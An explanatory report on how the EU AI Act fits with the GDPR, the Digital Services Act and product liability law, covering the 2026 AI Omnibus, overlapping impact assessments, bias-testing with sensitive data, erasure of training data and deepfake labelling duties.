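# How the EU AI Act fits with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and product liability law

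## What coherence means and how the laws are meant to fit together

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through several laws, but wrote only one of them, the AI Act of 2024, for that purpose. The others deal with personal data, online platforms, product safety or compensation for damage, and they apply to any AI system within their scope. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs a risk management system and technical documentation, among other things, because recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, because CVs are personal data. If a very large professional network builds the software into its site, the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies too.

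Regulatory coherence is the degree to which laws that apply to the same conduct fit together without contradiction, needless repetition or gaps. It is broader than consistency, which only requires that a company can obey both laws. For example, two laws that make a company write nearly the same risk assessment twice, on two forms and for two authorities, are consistent but still incoherent. An *overlap* occurs when two laws have similar requirements, an *inconsistency* occurs when their requirements conflict, and a *gap* is a problem that no law settles.

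The EU treaties provide a modest legal basis for coherence. Article 7 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) obliges the Union to ensure "consistency between its policies and activities", and Article 13 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets the institutions a similar aim. The French text of both articles uses *cohérence* where the English uses *consistency*, so the treaties do not distinguish between the two words. Both articles address the institutions, and neither provides a rule for companies that must do the same thing twice.

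Coherence has a larger role in the European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines, its rules for preparing and reviewing legislation. It is one of five criteria for judging a law, alongside effectiveness, efficiency, relevance and EU added value, and covers both how the law's own parts fit together and how the law fits with others. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the draft of what became the AI Omnibus, sets the same five criteria for regular evaluations of the AI Act.

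### The laws

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights against harm from AI systems. Most of its duties fall on *providers*, who develop a system (or have it developed) and market it or put it into service under their own name. *Deployers*, who use a system professionally, have lighter duties. The Act's strict requirements cover high-risk systems, which either have a sensitive use listed in Annex III or are a safety component of a regulated product (Annex I). National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.

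The GDPR protects people when others process their personal data. It binds *controllers*, who decide why and how to process the data, and *processors*, who process it on the controllers' behalf. National data protection authorities enforce it and coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

The DSA protects users of online services against illegal content and, on the largest services, against systemic risks such as harm to elections or children. It applies to intermediaries of all sizes and places extra duties on very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission supervises these extra duties, and national coordinators supervise most of the others.

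The revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) lets people claim compensation when a defective product harms them. Manufacturers, including software makers, are liable even if they were not at fault. Injured people enforce the directive by suing in a national court, not through a regulator. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Sectoral product law means the EU safety laws that each cover one type of product, such as machinery, medical devices or toys. Before selling a product, manufacturers must show that it is safe, in some cases to an independent testing body. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale.

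### The legal tools that join them

The simplest way to fit the laws together is the *without-prejudice clause*, a provision that leaves another law fully in force. Article 2 of the AI Act has several. Paragraph 5 preserves the DSA's rules on when an intermediary is liable for what its users post. Paragraph 7 preserves the GDPR, with exceptions for using sensitive data to detect bias and for using data in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, kept both exceptions and widened the one for bias. That exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers deployers of those systems, as well as other AI systems and models.

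Such a clause stops a new law from implicitly repealing an old one. It does not prevent repetition, because both duties remain in force. The recruitment company, for example, cannot answer a GDPR complaint by pointing to its AI Act paperwork. Nor does the clause deal with side effects. A hosting service can lose its DSA protection from liability if it knows of illegal content and fails to act, but Article 2(5) does not settle whether knowledge gained while complying with the AI Act counts. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) list this as a gap in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*.

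When two rules conflict, lawyers usually apply the more specific one. For example, EU financial firms follow DORA, a law on digital resilience in their sector, in place of parts of the general cybersecurity directive, NIS2. This principle works only if the rules really conflict and lawyers agree on which is more specific. The AI Act regulates a technology and the GDPR a kind of information, so neither is plainly more specific than the other.

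Lawmakers can decide which law takes priority, and the European Union's AI Omnibus does so for some products. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where sectoral law may take priority over AI Act requirements because it protects people at least as well. This power covers only the product laws in Section A of Annex I, so it does not extend to the GDPR or the DSA.

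A *presumption of compliance* treats work done under one law as meeting a requirement of another. Under the AI Act's new Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system counts as meeting that Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The AI Omnibus repeats this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act to make it easier to find. A looser presumption applies to very large platforms that have assessed their risks under the DSA.

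A presumption relieves a company only as far as the two requirements match. The recruitment software may be secure and still need proof of accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Some presumptions also can't be used yet. The AI Act bases one on certificates from an EU cybersecurity scheme, but no suitable scheme existed when Graux and colleagues wrote in 2025.

The last tool is a *duty of authorities to cooperate*. The leading case is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in July 2023. The German competition authority had forbidden Meta, the owner of Facebook, to combine users' Facebook data with data from other services and websites without their consent. It reasoned that Meta's terms broke the GDPR and that this helped to show an abuse of market power. The court had to decide whether a competition authority could apply data protection law at all.

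The Court held that the competition authority could do so where necessary to establish the abuse, but only in sincere cooperation with the data protection authorities. It must first check for an existing decision on the same or similar conduct. If a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled, the competition authority may not depart from that reading of the GDPR, but may draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it has doubts, or if a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority and, where necessary, wait. If the authority does not object or answer within a reasonable time, the competition authority may proceed alone. In the *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, the EU's digital regulators in the DMA High Level Group interpret the case as imposing this duty to cooperate on authorities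 at both national and EU level.

Cooperation of this kind helps prevent two authorities from interpreting the same law in opposite ways, but it does not merge their cases. A company may still face two investigations of one practice under two laws. The European Union's AI Omnibus likewise obliges market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights bodies to "cooperate closely", but each keeps its own powers and independence. For large platforms, the preamble adds that authorities may use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or vice versa, only if the company agrees, which gives the company some control over how closely its supervisors can work together.

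### Two official diagnoses

The European Parliament's industry committee asked a team led by Hans Graux, of the law firm Timelex, roughly whether the tools work well enough. The team's study, published in October 2025, compares the AI Act with the GDPR, the DSA, three other laws on data and digital markets, three on cybersecurity, and the general framework for product safety. It leaves out liability because Parliament's legal affairs committee had commissioned a separate study of it. Its conclusions about the combined burden of the laws therefore don't cover the PLD.

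The paper's main finding is that each law has a reasonable purpose, but applying them all to the same company causes trouble. It describes three connected problems. The rules are burdensome, because even finding out which ones apply takes expertise that many firms cannot get. Responsibility for them is split among authorities with different priorities. They also lack a common logic, because lawmakers developed each one largely on its own. For example, the AI Act refers to providers and deployers, the GDPR to controllers and processors, and a third law to data holders and data users, and these categories do not fully match. Small firms are likely to suffer more than multinationals, according to the paper, because multinationals can better absorb the cost.

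By a rough count, the study's annex lists 28 points of contact between the AI Act and the other laws, and labels 17 of them overlaps, six gaps, two a mixture of both, and three inconsistencies. All three inconsistencies concern the GDPR. On this evidence, the laws rarely contradict each other outright, and the usual complaint is repetition. Not all 17 overlaps are burdens, though. One is an opportunity, because regulated data-sharing services could help AI companies manage their training data, and the team calls another hypothetical for now.

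The finding rests on legal analysis. Graux and colleagues promise "quantitative key findings" in their introduction, but the method they describe is a reading of the laws and of the academic and policy literature. They did not measure what any company spends. Their method can establish that two duties resemble each other, but not whether the second takes a week's work or an afternoon's. The dispute over burdens is mostly about the amount of extra work.

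Their recommendations come in three stages:

- In the short term, without changing any law, regulators should coordinate and issue joint guidance, including shared templates for the impact assessments that the GDPR and the AI Act both require.
- In the medium term, lawmakers could make small amendments. They could simplify the test for high-risk systems, for instance, or borrow the "block exemption" from competition law, so that a deployer who takes standard precautions in a standard use escapes some of the individual duties.
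- In the long term, the EU could rebuild its digital law around common principles and broad horizontal rules, with far fewer supervisors. The ideal version has no separate AI Act.

The team calls that ideal "naïve" in the short or even medium term. It also warns against treating any of the recommendations as a call for immediate action, because the AI Act did not yet fully apply and nobody had firm evidence of its effects. The Commission proposed its amendments the following month.

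The regulators' paper of December 2025 focuses more narrowly on vocabulary and enforcement. It comes from the DMA High Level Group, which brings together the authorities behind several EU digital laws. The group's members want the laws to use consistent terms for AI, possibly including a common definition of AI services. They also want to coordinate their work so that they neither punish the same conduct too heavily nor leave gaps in enforcement. One of their examples involves two laws with different purposes. The Digital Markets Act, the competition-style law for the largest tech companies, pushes those companies to share information, while the GDPR limits the use of personal data to what is necessary. Better definitions will not remove that tension, so somebody has to decide case by case.

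The paper has no cost figures either, and it proposes no repeals, which is perhaps to be expected from authorities writing about their own laws. Still, they agree with the Parliament study that the first step is coordination and guidance under existing laws.

### The two omnibus laws

In EU lawmaking, an *omnibus* is a bill that amends many laws at once. The Commission proposed two on 19 November 2025, after Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and repeated calls from national leaders for lighter rules.

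The first, the AI Omnibus, is now law. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. Parliament and the Council hurried because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, a year later than planned. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

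The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) rightly cautions companies against treating the delay as a general pause, because the bans on certain AI practices and the duties for general-purpose models already apply. The recruitment company must comply with the GDPR today, but with the AI Act's high-risk requirements only from December 2027. Until then, most claims about how the two sets of duties conflict in practice are forecasts.

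The second bill, the Data Omnibus, is still a proposal. It would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, and create a single entry point for reporting cyber incidents. According to *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus to make digital* (2026), by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, it would also repeal four data and platform laws and move parts of them into the Data Act. So far, the EU has changed the AI Act's rules where they overlap with the GDPR, but not the GDPR's.

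### What the savings estimate measures

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the whole package's administrative savings for businesses at up to EUR 5 billion by 2029. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), this total is three years of savings at EUR 1.34 billion a year, plus about EUR 1 billion in one-off savings. Cookie banners account for EUR 820 million of the annual savings. The amendments to the AI Act would save between EUR 297.2 and 433.2 million a year.

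| Change proposed in 2025 | Calculation | Saving per year | In the final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI ("AI literacy") | 222,750 companies × EUR 1,000 | EUR 222.75 million | A softer duty remains |
| Delay high-risk rules until standards exist | 34% of EUR 200–600 million | EUR 68–204 million | Fixed later dates |
| Have the AI Office supervise more systems | 62 fewer officials × EUR 60,000 | EUR 3.7 million, for public authorities | Yes, with exceptions |
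| Lighter paperwork for "small mid-caps", firms just above SME size | 1,250 companies × EUR 2,000 | EUR 2.5 million | Yes |
| End registration of systems exempt from high-risk status | 1,485 companies × EUR 100 | EUR 0.15 million | Registration stays, with less detail |

The evidence for the two big items is weak. For AI literacy, the Commission started from a survey of companies in its voluntary AI Pact, where 36% of respondents put the yearly cost at between zero and EUR 10,000. Because large firms were over-represented and many companies train their staff anyway, it settled on an average of up to EUR 1,000. The 34% in the second row comes from the same survey, in which companies guessed how much more compliance would cost without standards. The Commission applied that figure to cost estimates from its original impact assessment of the AI Act.

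Part of this estimate no longer holds under the final law, because companies must still take measures to support AI literacy, although they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. If this weaker duty cost as much as the old one, the estimate would fall to roughly EUR 74 to 210 million. The true figure is presumably between the two ranges, but it can't be calculated from the Commission's document.

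Hardly any of these savings come from removing overlaps between laws. Literacy training duplicates nothing in the GDPR or the DSA, and the delay avoids the costs caused by standards not being ready. The European Commission says it has no reliable evidence from which to calculate savings for its other simplification measures, including those on how the AI Act interacts with other laws. The package's one large estimate for removing an overlap is EUR 41.5 million a year for the single entry point for cyber incidents, which is part of the Data Omnibus. The complaint that the AI Act makes companies do the same work twice may well be justified, but the official estimate does not measure the cost of that duplication.

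Critics also object that the Commission never carried out a full impact assessment, in which it normally compares several policy options before proposing a law. The Commission replied that the amendments were technical and left no options it could meaningfully compare, and that the staff document explained the reasoning and the savings. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus* calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings, for instance if vaguer rules create new uncertainty. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for Parliament's internal market committee, separates administrative simplification from changes to the substance of safeguards, and finds both in the package.

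The charge of one-sidedness is partly unfair. The staff document does discuss fundamental rights, and it acknowledges that a delay could postpone the AI Act's benefits for them. It calls this proportionate, but its total counts the savings and not the lost benefits. The claim that there were no options to compare is less convincing now that Parliament and the Council have chosen different ones on literacy, registration and the dates. Lack of time would have been a better defence, because the August 2026 deadline was so close. That defence is not available for the Data Omnibus, and while the AI Omnibus was still under negotiation, the Jacques Delors Centre pointed out that Parliament could still request an impact assessment for the Data Omnibus.

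## The AI Act and the GDPR

Suppose a city buys the recruitment software to rank applicants for its jobs. Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider of this high-risk system and the city is its deployer. Under the GDPR, the city is the controller of the applicants' data, because it decides why to collect their CVs and what to do with them.

The vendor's role under the GDPR depends on what it does with personal data. If it hosts the software and handles CVs only on the city's instructions, it is a processor. It was a controller when it trained the model on other people's CVs for its own product, and it becomes one again if it uses the city's applicants' data to improve the next version. Under the AI Act, a city that puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

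### Two assessments of one system

The city needs both a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A private employer using the same software would normally need only the DPIA.

| | DPIA (Article 35 GDPR) | FRIA (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any controller | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
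| Trigger | Processing likely to carry a high risk | Use of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | Before processing starts | Before first use |
| Contents | The processing and its purposes, whether it is necessary and proportionate, risks to people, safeguards | How, how long and how often the city will use the system, who is affected, likely harms, human oversight, plans for complaints and for harm that occurs |
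| Recipient | Stays with the controller, who must consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains | Market surveillance authority, which receives the results |
| Update | At least when the risk changes | When the deployer considers that part of it is out of date |

The city must complete the DPIA before it processes any applications, but the FRIA duty only starts on 2 December 2027, and later for some systems. Under the European Union's AI Omnibus, high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if the same model was on the market before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly. The DPIA may therefore be the city's only formal assessment of the software for several years.

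Article 27(4) of the AI Act links the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It used to provide that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the FRIA's requirements, without explaining how. The AI Omnibus now lets the deployer cross-refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. A city that uses AI to rank job applicants could reuse its description of how CVs pass through the system, its list of affected groups and much of its analysis of discrimination. It would still have to add how often it will use the software, who can overrule a ranking and how rejected applicants can complain. The AI Office must also produce a questionnaire for the FRIA with room for cross-references to the DPIA.

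Some practitioners have already combined the DPIA and the FRIA in one document. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* by DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, starts with one shared description of the project, the AI system and the organisations involved, followed by separate checks of whether the law requires each assessment. The template shows that a single document is feasible, but at 64 pages it takes a lot of work to complete.

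### When the provider updates the system

Suppose the vendor then releases an update with a retrained ranking model. The vendor must repeat its conformity assessment if the update is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The city must update its FRIA if it considers that something in that assessment has changed, and review its DPIA if the risk has changed. An update that the vendor planned for in the original assessment may not require a new conformity assessment, but it can still change which applicants reach the shortlist.

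Each party is formally responsible for its own assessment, but the laws don't make clear who has to notice that a new one is due. Only the city knows who its applicants are, and it may not learn that the vendor has changed the model, especially if the software runs on the vendor's servers. Each side could reasonably wait for the other to act. If the vendor is a processor, the GDPR requires it to help the city with the DPIA. The AI Act requires the vendor to supply instructions for use, but has no equally specific duty to help with the FRIA.

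The city's best protection is probably its contract, which could require the vendor to announce each update and report how it affects different groups of applicants. Knowing about updates also matters because a significant redesign after December 2027 would end the transitional period.

### Two meanings of "high risk"

Both laws impose heavier duties when risk is high, but they define high risk differently. The AI Act classifies a system by its listed use, so recruitment software is high-risk whether an employer receives ten applications or ten thousand. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by format, but not if it profiles people, as software that ranks applicants does.

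The GDPR gives some examples of high-risk processing but otherwise leaves the controller to judge the risk from the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. For a city that uses software to process job applications, the risk would grow if it combined CVs with health records and shrink if it used the software only to check that forms were complete. An analysis of staff sick leave could require a data protection impact assessment even if it involved no AI.

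The categories therefore overlap but do not match. Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a conference in 2026 that anyone who needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA too, but that the reverse does not always hold. Falling into either category does not make a system lawful. The city could have a properly certified recruitment tool and still have no good reason to collect half of the data it feeds into the tool.

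Graux and colleagues argue that the two assessments cause duplication and uncertainty, because they often apply to the same case but differ in scope, procedure and supervisor. They also consider the two laws' transparency and logging duties redundant. In the city's case, the same staff would describe the same software and risk of discrimination twice to satisfy two authorities.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the laws protect different things. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects rights over personal data. Stephan Geering, a compliance officer at the education software company Blackboard, made a similar point about transparency at the conference Roccia reported on. Under the GDPR, transparency lets people exercise their rights, while for AI it can help build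 trust in the technology.

That reply is a better argument for two laws than for two documents. A DPIA covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which include more than privacy, so a proper DPIA of recruitment software already has to address discrimination. Still, only the DPIA tests whether the city needs to process the data, and only the FRIA is certain to cover people whose data the city never handles, such as those who never applied because the software did not show them the job advertisement. The two assessments overlap mainly in the description and the risk analysis, which Article 27(4) lets the city reuse. The city will still have to follow two sets of rules on when to update and deal with two authorities.

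### Sensitive data for detecting bias

To test whether hiring software ranks applicants from an ethnic minority lower, the tester needs to know which applicants belong to that minority. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on the list, so testing for those biases needs no such exception. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and job applicants may not feel free to refuse.

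Article 10(5) of the original AI Act also allowed the vendor to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not allow the city, as a deployer, to do so, even if the bias came from how the city used the software.

In its AI Omnibus proposal, the Commission moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to the providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. It also loosened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

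In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle. They accepted that undetected bias may do more harm than the processing needed to find it, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they wanted tighter limits, and the final text includes many of the limits they asked for.

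| Request in the January 2026 opinion | Final law | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict necessity for everyone | Strict necessity for everyone | Yes |
| Outside high-risk systems, only biases with sufficiently serious effects | Biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination | Partly |
| Examples of systems that justify the extension | One in the preamble: tools that score applications for public permits or licences | Partly |
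| Clarity on whether the newly covered companies have a duty to look for bias | The new paragraph creates no such duty | Yes |
| Recognition that data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing | General clauses preserve the GDPR and the authorities' powers, but Article 4a does not mention them | Partly |

The limit on seriousness is weak, because almost any bias against an ethnic group affects a fundamental right. The conditions that the European Union carried over from Article 10(5) restrict use more. Sensitive data may be used only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Whoever uses the sensitive data must pseudonymise them, control and document access to them, keep them from other parties, record why they were needed, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

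Two of these conditions are awkward for the city. It may find a bias that only the vendor can correct, but it can't send the vendor the sensitive data that prove the bias, though Article 4a does not settle whether a processor counts as one of the "other parties". The city may also have to collect new data after every update, because it must delete the old data once a bias is corrected.

The absence of a duty also complicates the legal basis, because the GDPR requires one under Article 6 as well as an exception under Article 9. A provider of a high-risk system can rely on its obligation under the AI Act to examine its data for bias, but a deployer without that obligation needs another basis. The city could probably rely on its public tasks, and a private employer on its legitimate interests, but the EDPB and EDPS were right to warn that the word "may" alone leaves room for doubt. Geering thought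 that even after the widening "the balance isn't quite right yet".

Article 4a already applies, although the high-risk requirements do not, so that providers can test their systems in advance.

Lawmakers accepted only some of the two authorities' other requests. They kept the requirement to register exempt systems, but did not keep the full duty on AI literacy. Data protection authorities will help supervise regulatory sandboxes that involve personal data, but the EDPB did not get the observer's seat it wanted on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act.

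### Erasure, logs and trained models

The GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the controller no longer needs it. The AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A rejected applicant might ask the city to delete all her data while it still holds logs showing how the software ranked her.

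Lawyers can mostly resolve the conflict over logs. The right to erasure does not cover data that a controller must keep under a legal obligation, so the city can refuse to delete the required logs during the six months. After that it needs another reason to keep them, such as defending itself against a discrimination claim. The drafting is a little circular, because the AI Act's minimum period does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's exception to erasure relies on legal obligations like the one in the AI Act. A sensible reading is that the city must keep the logs but should leave out unnecessary personal details. Keeping them may also help the applicant, since they could be her best evidence.

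Data protection rights are harder to apply to trained models. Suppose that someone's old CV was in the vendor's training data and she asks the vendor to erase it. Deleting the file does not remove its influence on the model. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB took the view that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data from it. If the model is not anonymous, the vendor may have to retrain it, use a technique that approximately removes the CV's influence, or filter the outputs. Graux and colleagues count access, correction and erasure in such models among the unresolved questions between the two laws.

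Retraining a model to honour an erasure request could change the system enough to require a new conformity assessment under the AI Act. It is easier to limit the personal data used in training from the start. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, recommends filtering out unneeded personal data before collection and, where feasible, replacing real data with synthetic data before training. These measures do not help with models already on the market.

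### What the Data Omnibus would change

The Commission's Data Omnibus proposal would add two AI provisions to the GDPR. One of them, a new Article 88c, would confirm that companies may rely on *legitimate interests* to develop and operate AI. This legal basis permits processing personal data without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the controller's. Companies would have to minimise the data and give people an unconditional right to object.

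The other provision is a new exception to Article 9. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* describe it as covering "residual" sensitive data, which end up in a training set or model despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

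Article 88c would probably have less effect than one would expect from the debate about it. The EDPB already accepts in its scraping guidelines that private developers can rely on legitimate interests if the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary and the person's rights do not take precedence. The article would give the vendor some certainty, but it would not help the city, because public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

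The exception for sensitive data matters more, because Article 9 of the GDPR has no general exception for legitimate interests. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together in bulk and cannot separate them, the prohibition in Article 9 applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Any large collection of web pages contains sensitive data. Businesses argue that a strict reading of the law makes it almost impossible to train large models lawfully, and that they need one clear EU-wide rule instead of differing national interpretations.

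Privacy groups such as Vienna-based noyb object that the proposal favours AI over other technologies, although the GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral. A company could have more freedom with data in an AI system than with the same data in an ordinary database. The groups also fear that the "disproportionate effort" wording will most benefit companies with the largest and least carefully collected datasets. They add that a right to object is of little use to people who do not know that a developer has their data, and the EDPB notes that scraping often happens without people's knowledge.

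There is a strong case for some exception to Article 9, since even a careful developer cannot guarantee that a web-scale dataset contains no sensitive data. The case for Article 88c is weaker because existing law already allows most of what it would permit. The Article 9 exception would not replace Article 4a, because it covers sensitive data that are present by accident, whereas a bias test uses them deliberately.

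The bill would also affect the city's paperwork, because the Commission wants a common DPIA template and EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not require a DPIA. Unless the EDPB and the AI Office coordinate, the city could end up with incompatible official forms for the DPIA and the FRIA.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the bill had not become law by early December. Developers therefore cannot yet rely on either AI provision.

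A smaller change to the GDPR is closer to becoming law. Pliauškaitė reports that Parliament adopted a separate package, Omnibus IV, on 24 November 2026, and that the package awaits the Council's final approval. It would free small mid-caps from keeping records of their data processing in many cases where the risk is not high. A company that used Article 4a would still have to record why it needed the sensitive data.

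### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB have been drafting joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but the dates have slipped. Andrews reported in late 2025 that the guidelines should be ready early the next year (*Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026, an EU official said that the guidelines would not wait for the omnibus negotiations and that a draft would follow in the coming months (Bertuzzi, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*, 2026). In June, Roccia still expected a draft soon and a final version by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December. Meanwhile, the EDPB has finished its comparable *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026).

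The joint guidelines are to cover transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Pažereckaitė indicated that they could allow a single document to serve as both the DPIA and the FRIA. Since the AI Omnibus already allows the city to copy parts of one into the other, guidance would be more useful on the questions the Omnibus leaves open, above all who must reassess the software after an update and whether the city may share sensitive data with a vendor that has to correct the bias.

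## The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

A city that uses software to rank its own job applicants has no duties under the DSA. But a very large professional network that builds the same software into its site must also assess whether the software harms people on a large scale, for instance by showing well-paid jobs mainly to men. The DSA calls such harms *systemic risks*. The AI Act uses the same term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other products.

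### Two duties to assess systemic risk

| | Articles 34 and 35 DSA | Article 55 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations in training |
| What they assess | The service, its algorithms and "related systems" | The model, whatever product it ends up in |
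| Typical risks | Illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health or minors | Large-scale harm from the model's capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Main work | Assessment every year and before risky new features, followed by measures to reduce the risks | Testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
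| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | Supervision by the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |

Both duties apply when a platform adds a chatbot that runs on such a model. If the chatbot invents voting dates, that is a risk of both the service and the model. According to the Parliament study by Graux and colleagues, as summarised in MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem*, the laws use different methods, and it is unclear how far an assessment under one can satisfy the other. The MediaLaws piece also describes a November 2025 Commission review of how the DSA interacts with more than fifty other legal acts. The AI Act was among those that most often raised possible overlaps or ambiguities.

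Recital 118 of the AI Act is a partial solution. When a very large platform or search engine embeds an AI system or model, the DSA's risk management rules apply to that system or model. Under the recital, the company is then presumed to have met the AI Act's "corresponding obligations". This presumption does not apply if "significant systemic risks not covered by" the DSA "emerge and are identified in such models".

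This presumption saves less work than it seems to. Someone still has to test the model for risks that the DSA does not cover, and testing is a large part of what Article 55 requires. The DSA also has no equivalent of the duty to protect the model itself from theft, so the presumption cannot cover that duty. If the company sells the same model to other businesses, it needs a full assessment for those uses anyway. Finally, the presumption appears in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but cannot override its articles, and Article 55 contains no such exception.

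### Chatbots and AI search

Graux and colleagues expected large platforms to face both assessments, especially where they offer general-purpose models through their services. Formally, the overlap is narrow because it requires both a designated service and a model with systemic risk. When the study came out in October 2025, the Commission had not designated any chatbot.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and the extra duties apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with this status (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

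The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Most people use ChatGPT for more than search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the chat function does not necessarily search the web, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate it separately. They see a case for treating it as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its DSA assessment. Otherwise the assessment could cover a user who asks for today's news but leave out one who asks for advice about depression, although the same model may answer both.

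The overlap therefore involves few companies but many users. Google Search and X, both designated services that include generative AI from their own corporate groups, together reach a large share of the EU's population. A search engine that licenses another company's model is a harder case, because recital 118 does not explain whether the search engine's DSA assessment also helps the model's developer comply with the AI Act.

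### One fake image, from generator to platform

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a mayoral candidate accepting an envelope of cash, then posts it on a very large social network.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the generator's provider to mark the picture in a machine-readable way, so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. They now risk fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. A campaign consultant who made the picture for work would be a deployer, but a private individual would not.

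The social network has its own duties under the DSA. The measures a very large platform can take against systemic risks include prominent labels on realistic fakes and a simple way for users to flag them (Article 35(1)(k)). The article does not expressly require the platform to look for the generator's mark, and a screenshot or crop may destroy the mark before the picture reaches the platform. If someone reports the picture, the platform must decide promptly and carefully whether it is illegal. A picture is not illegal merely because it is fake, so the decision may depend on national defamation law.

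Voters could see an unlabelled fake even if everyone in this chain obeyed the law. The provider marked it, the private user had no duty to disclose it, and the platform received no report and no mark it could read. The legal gap is wider for smaller platforms, because Article 35 does not apply to them.

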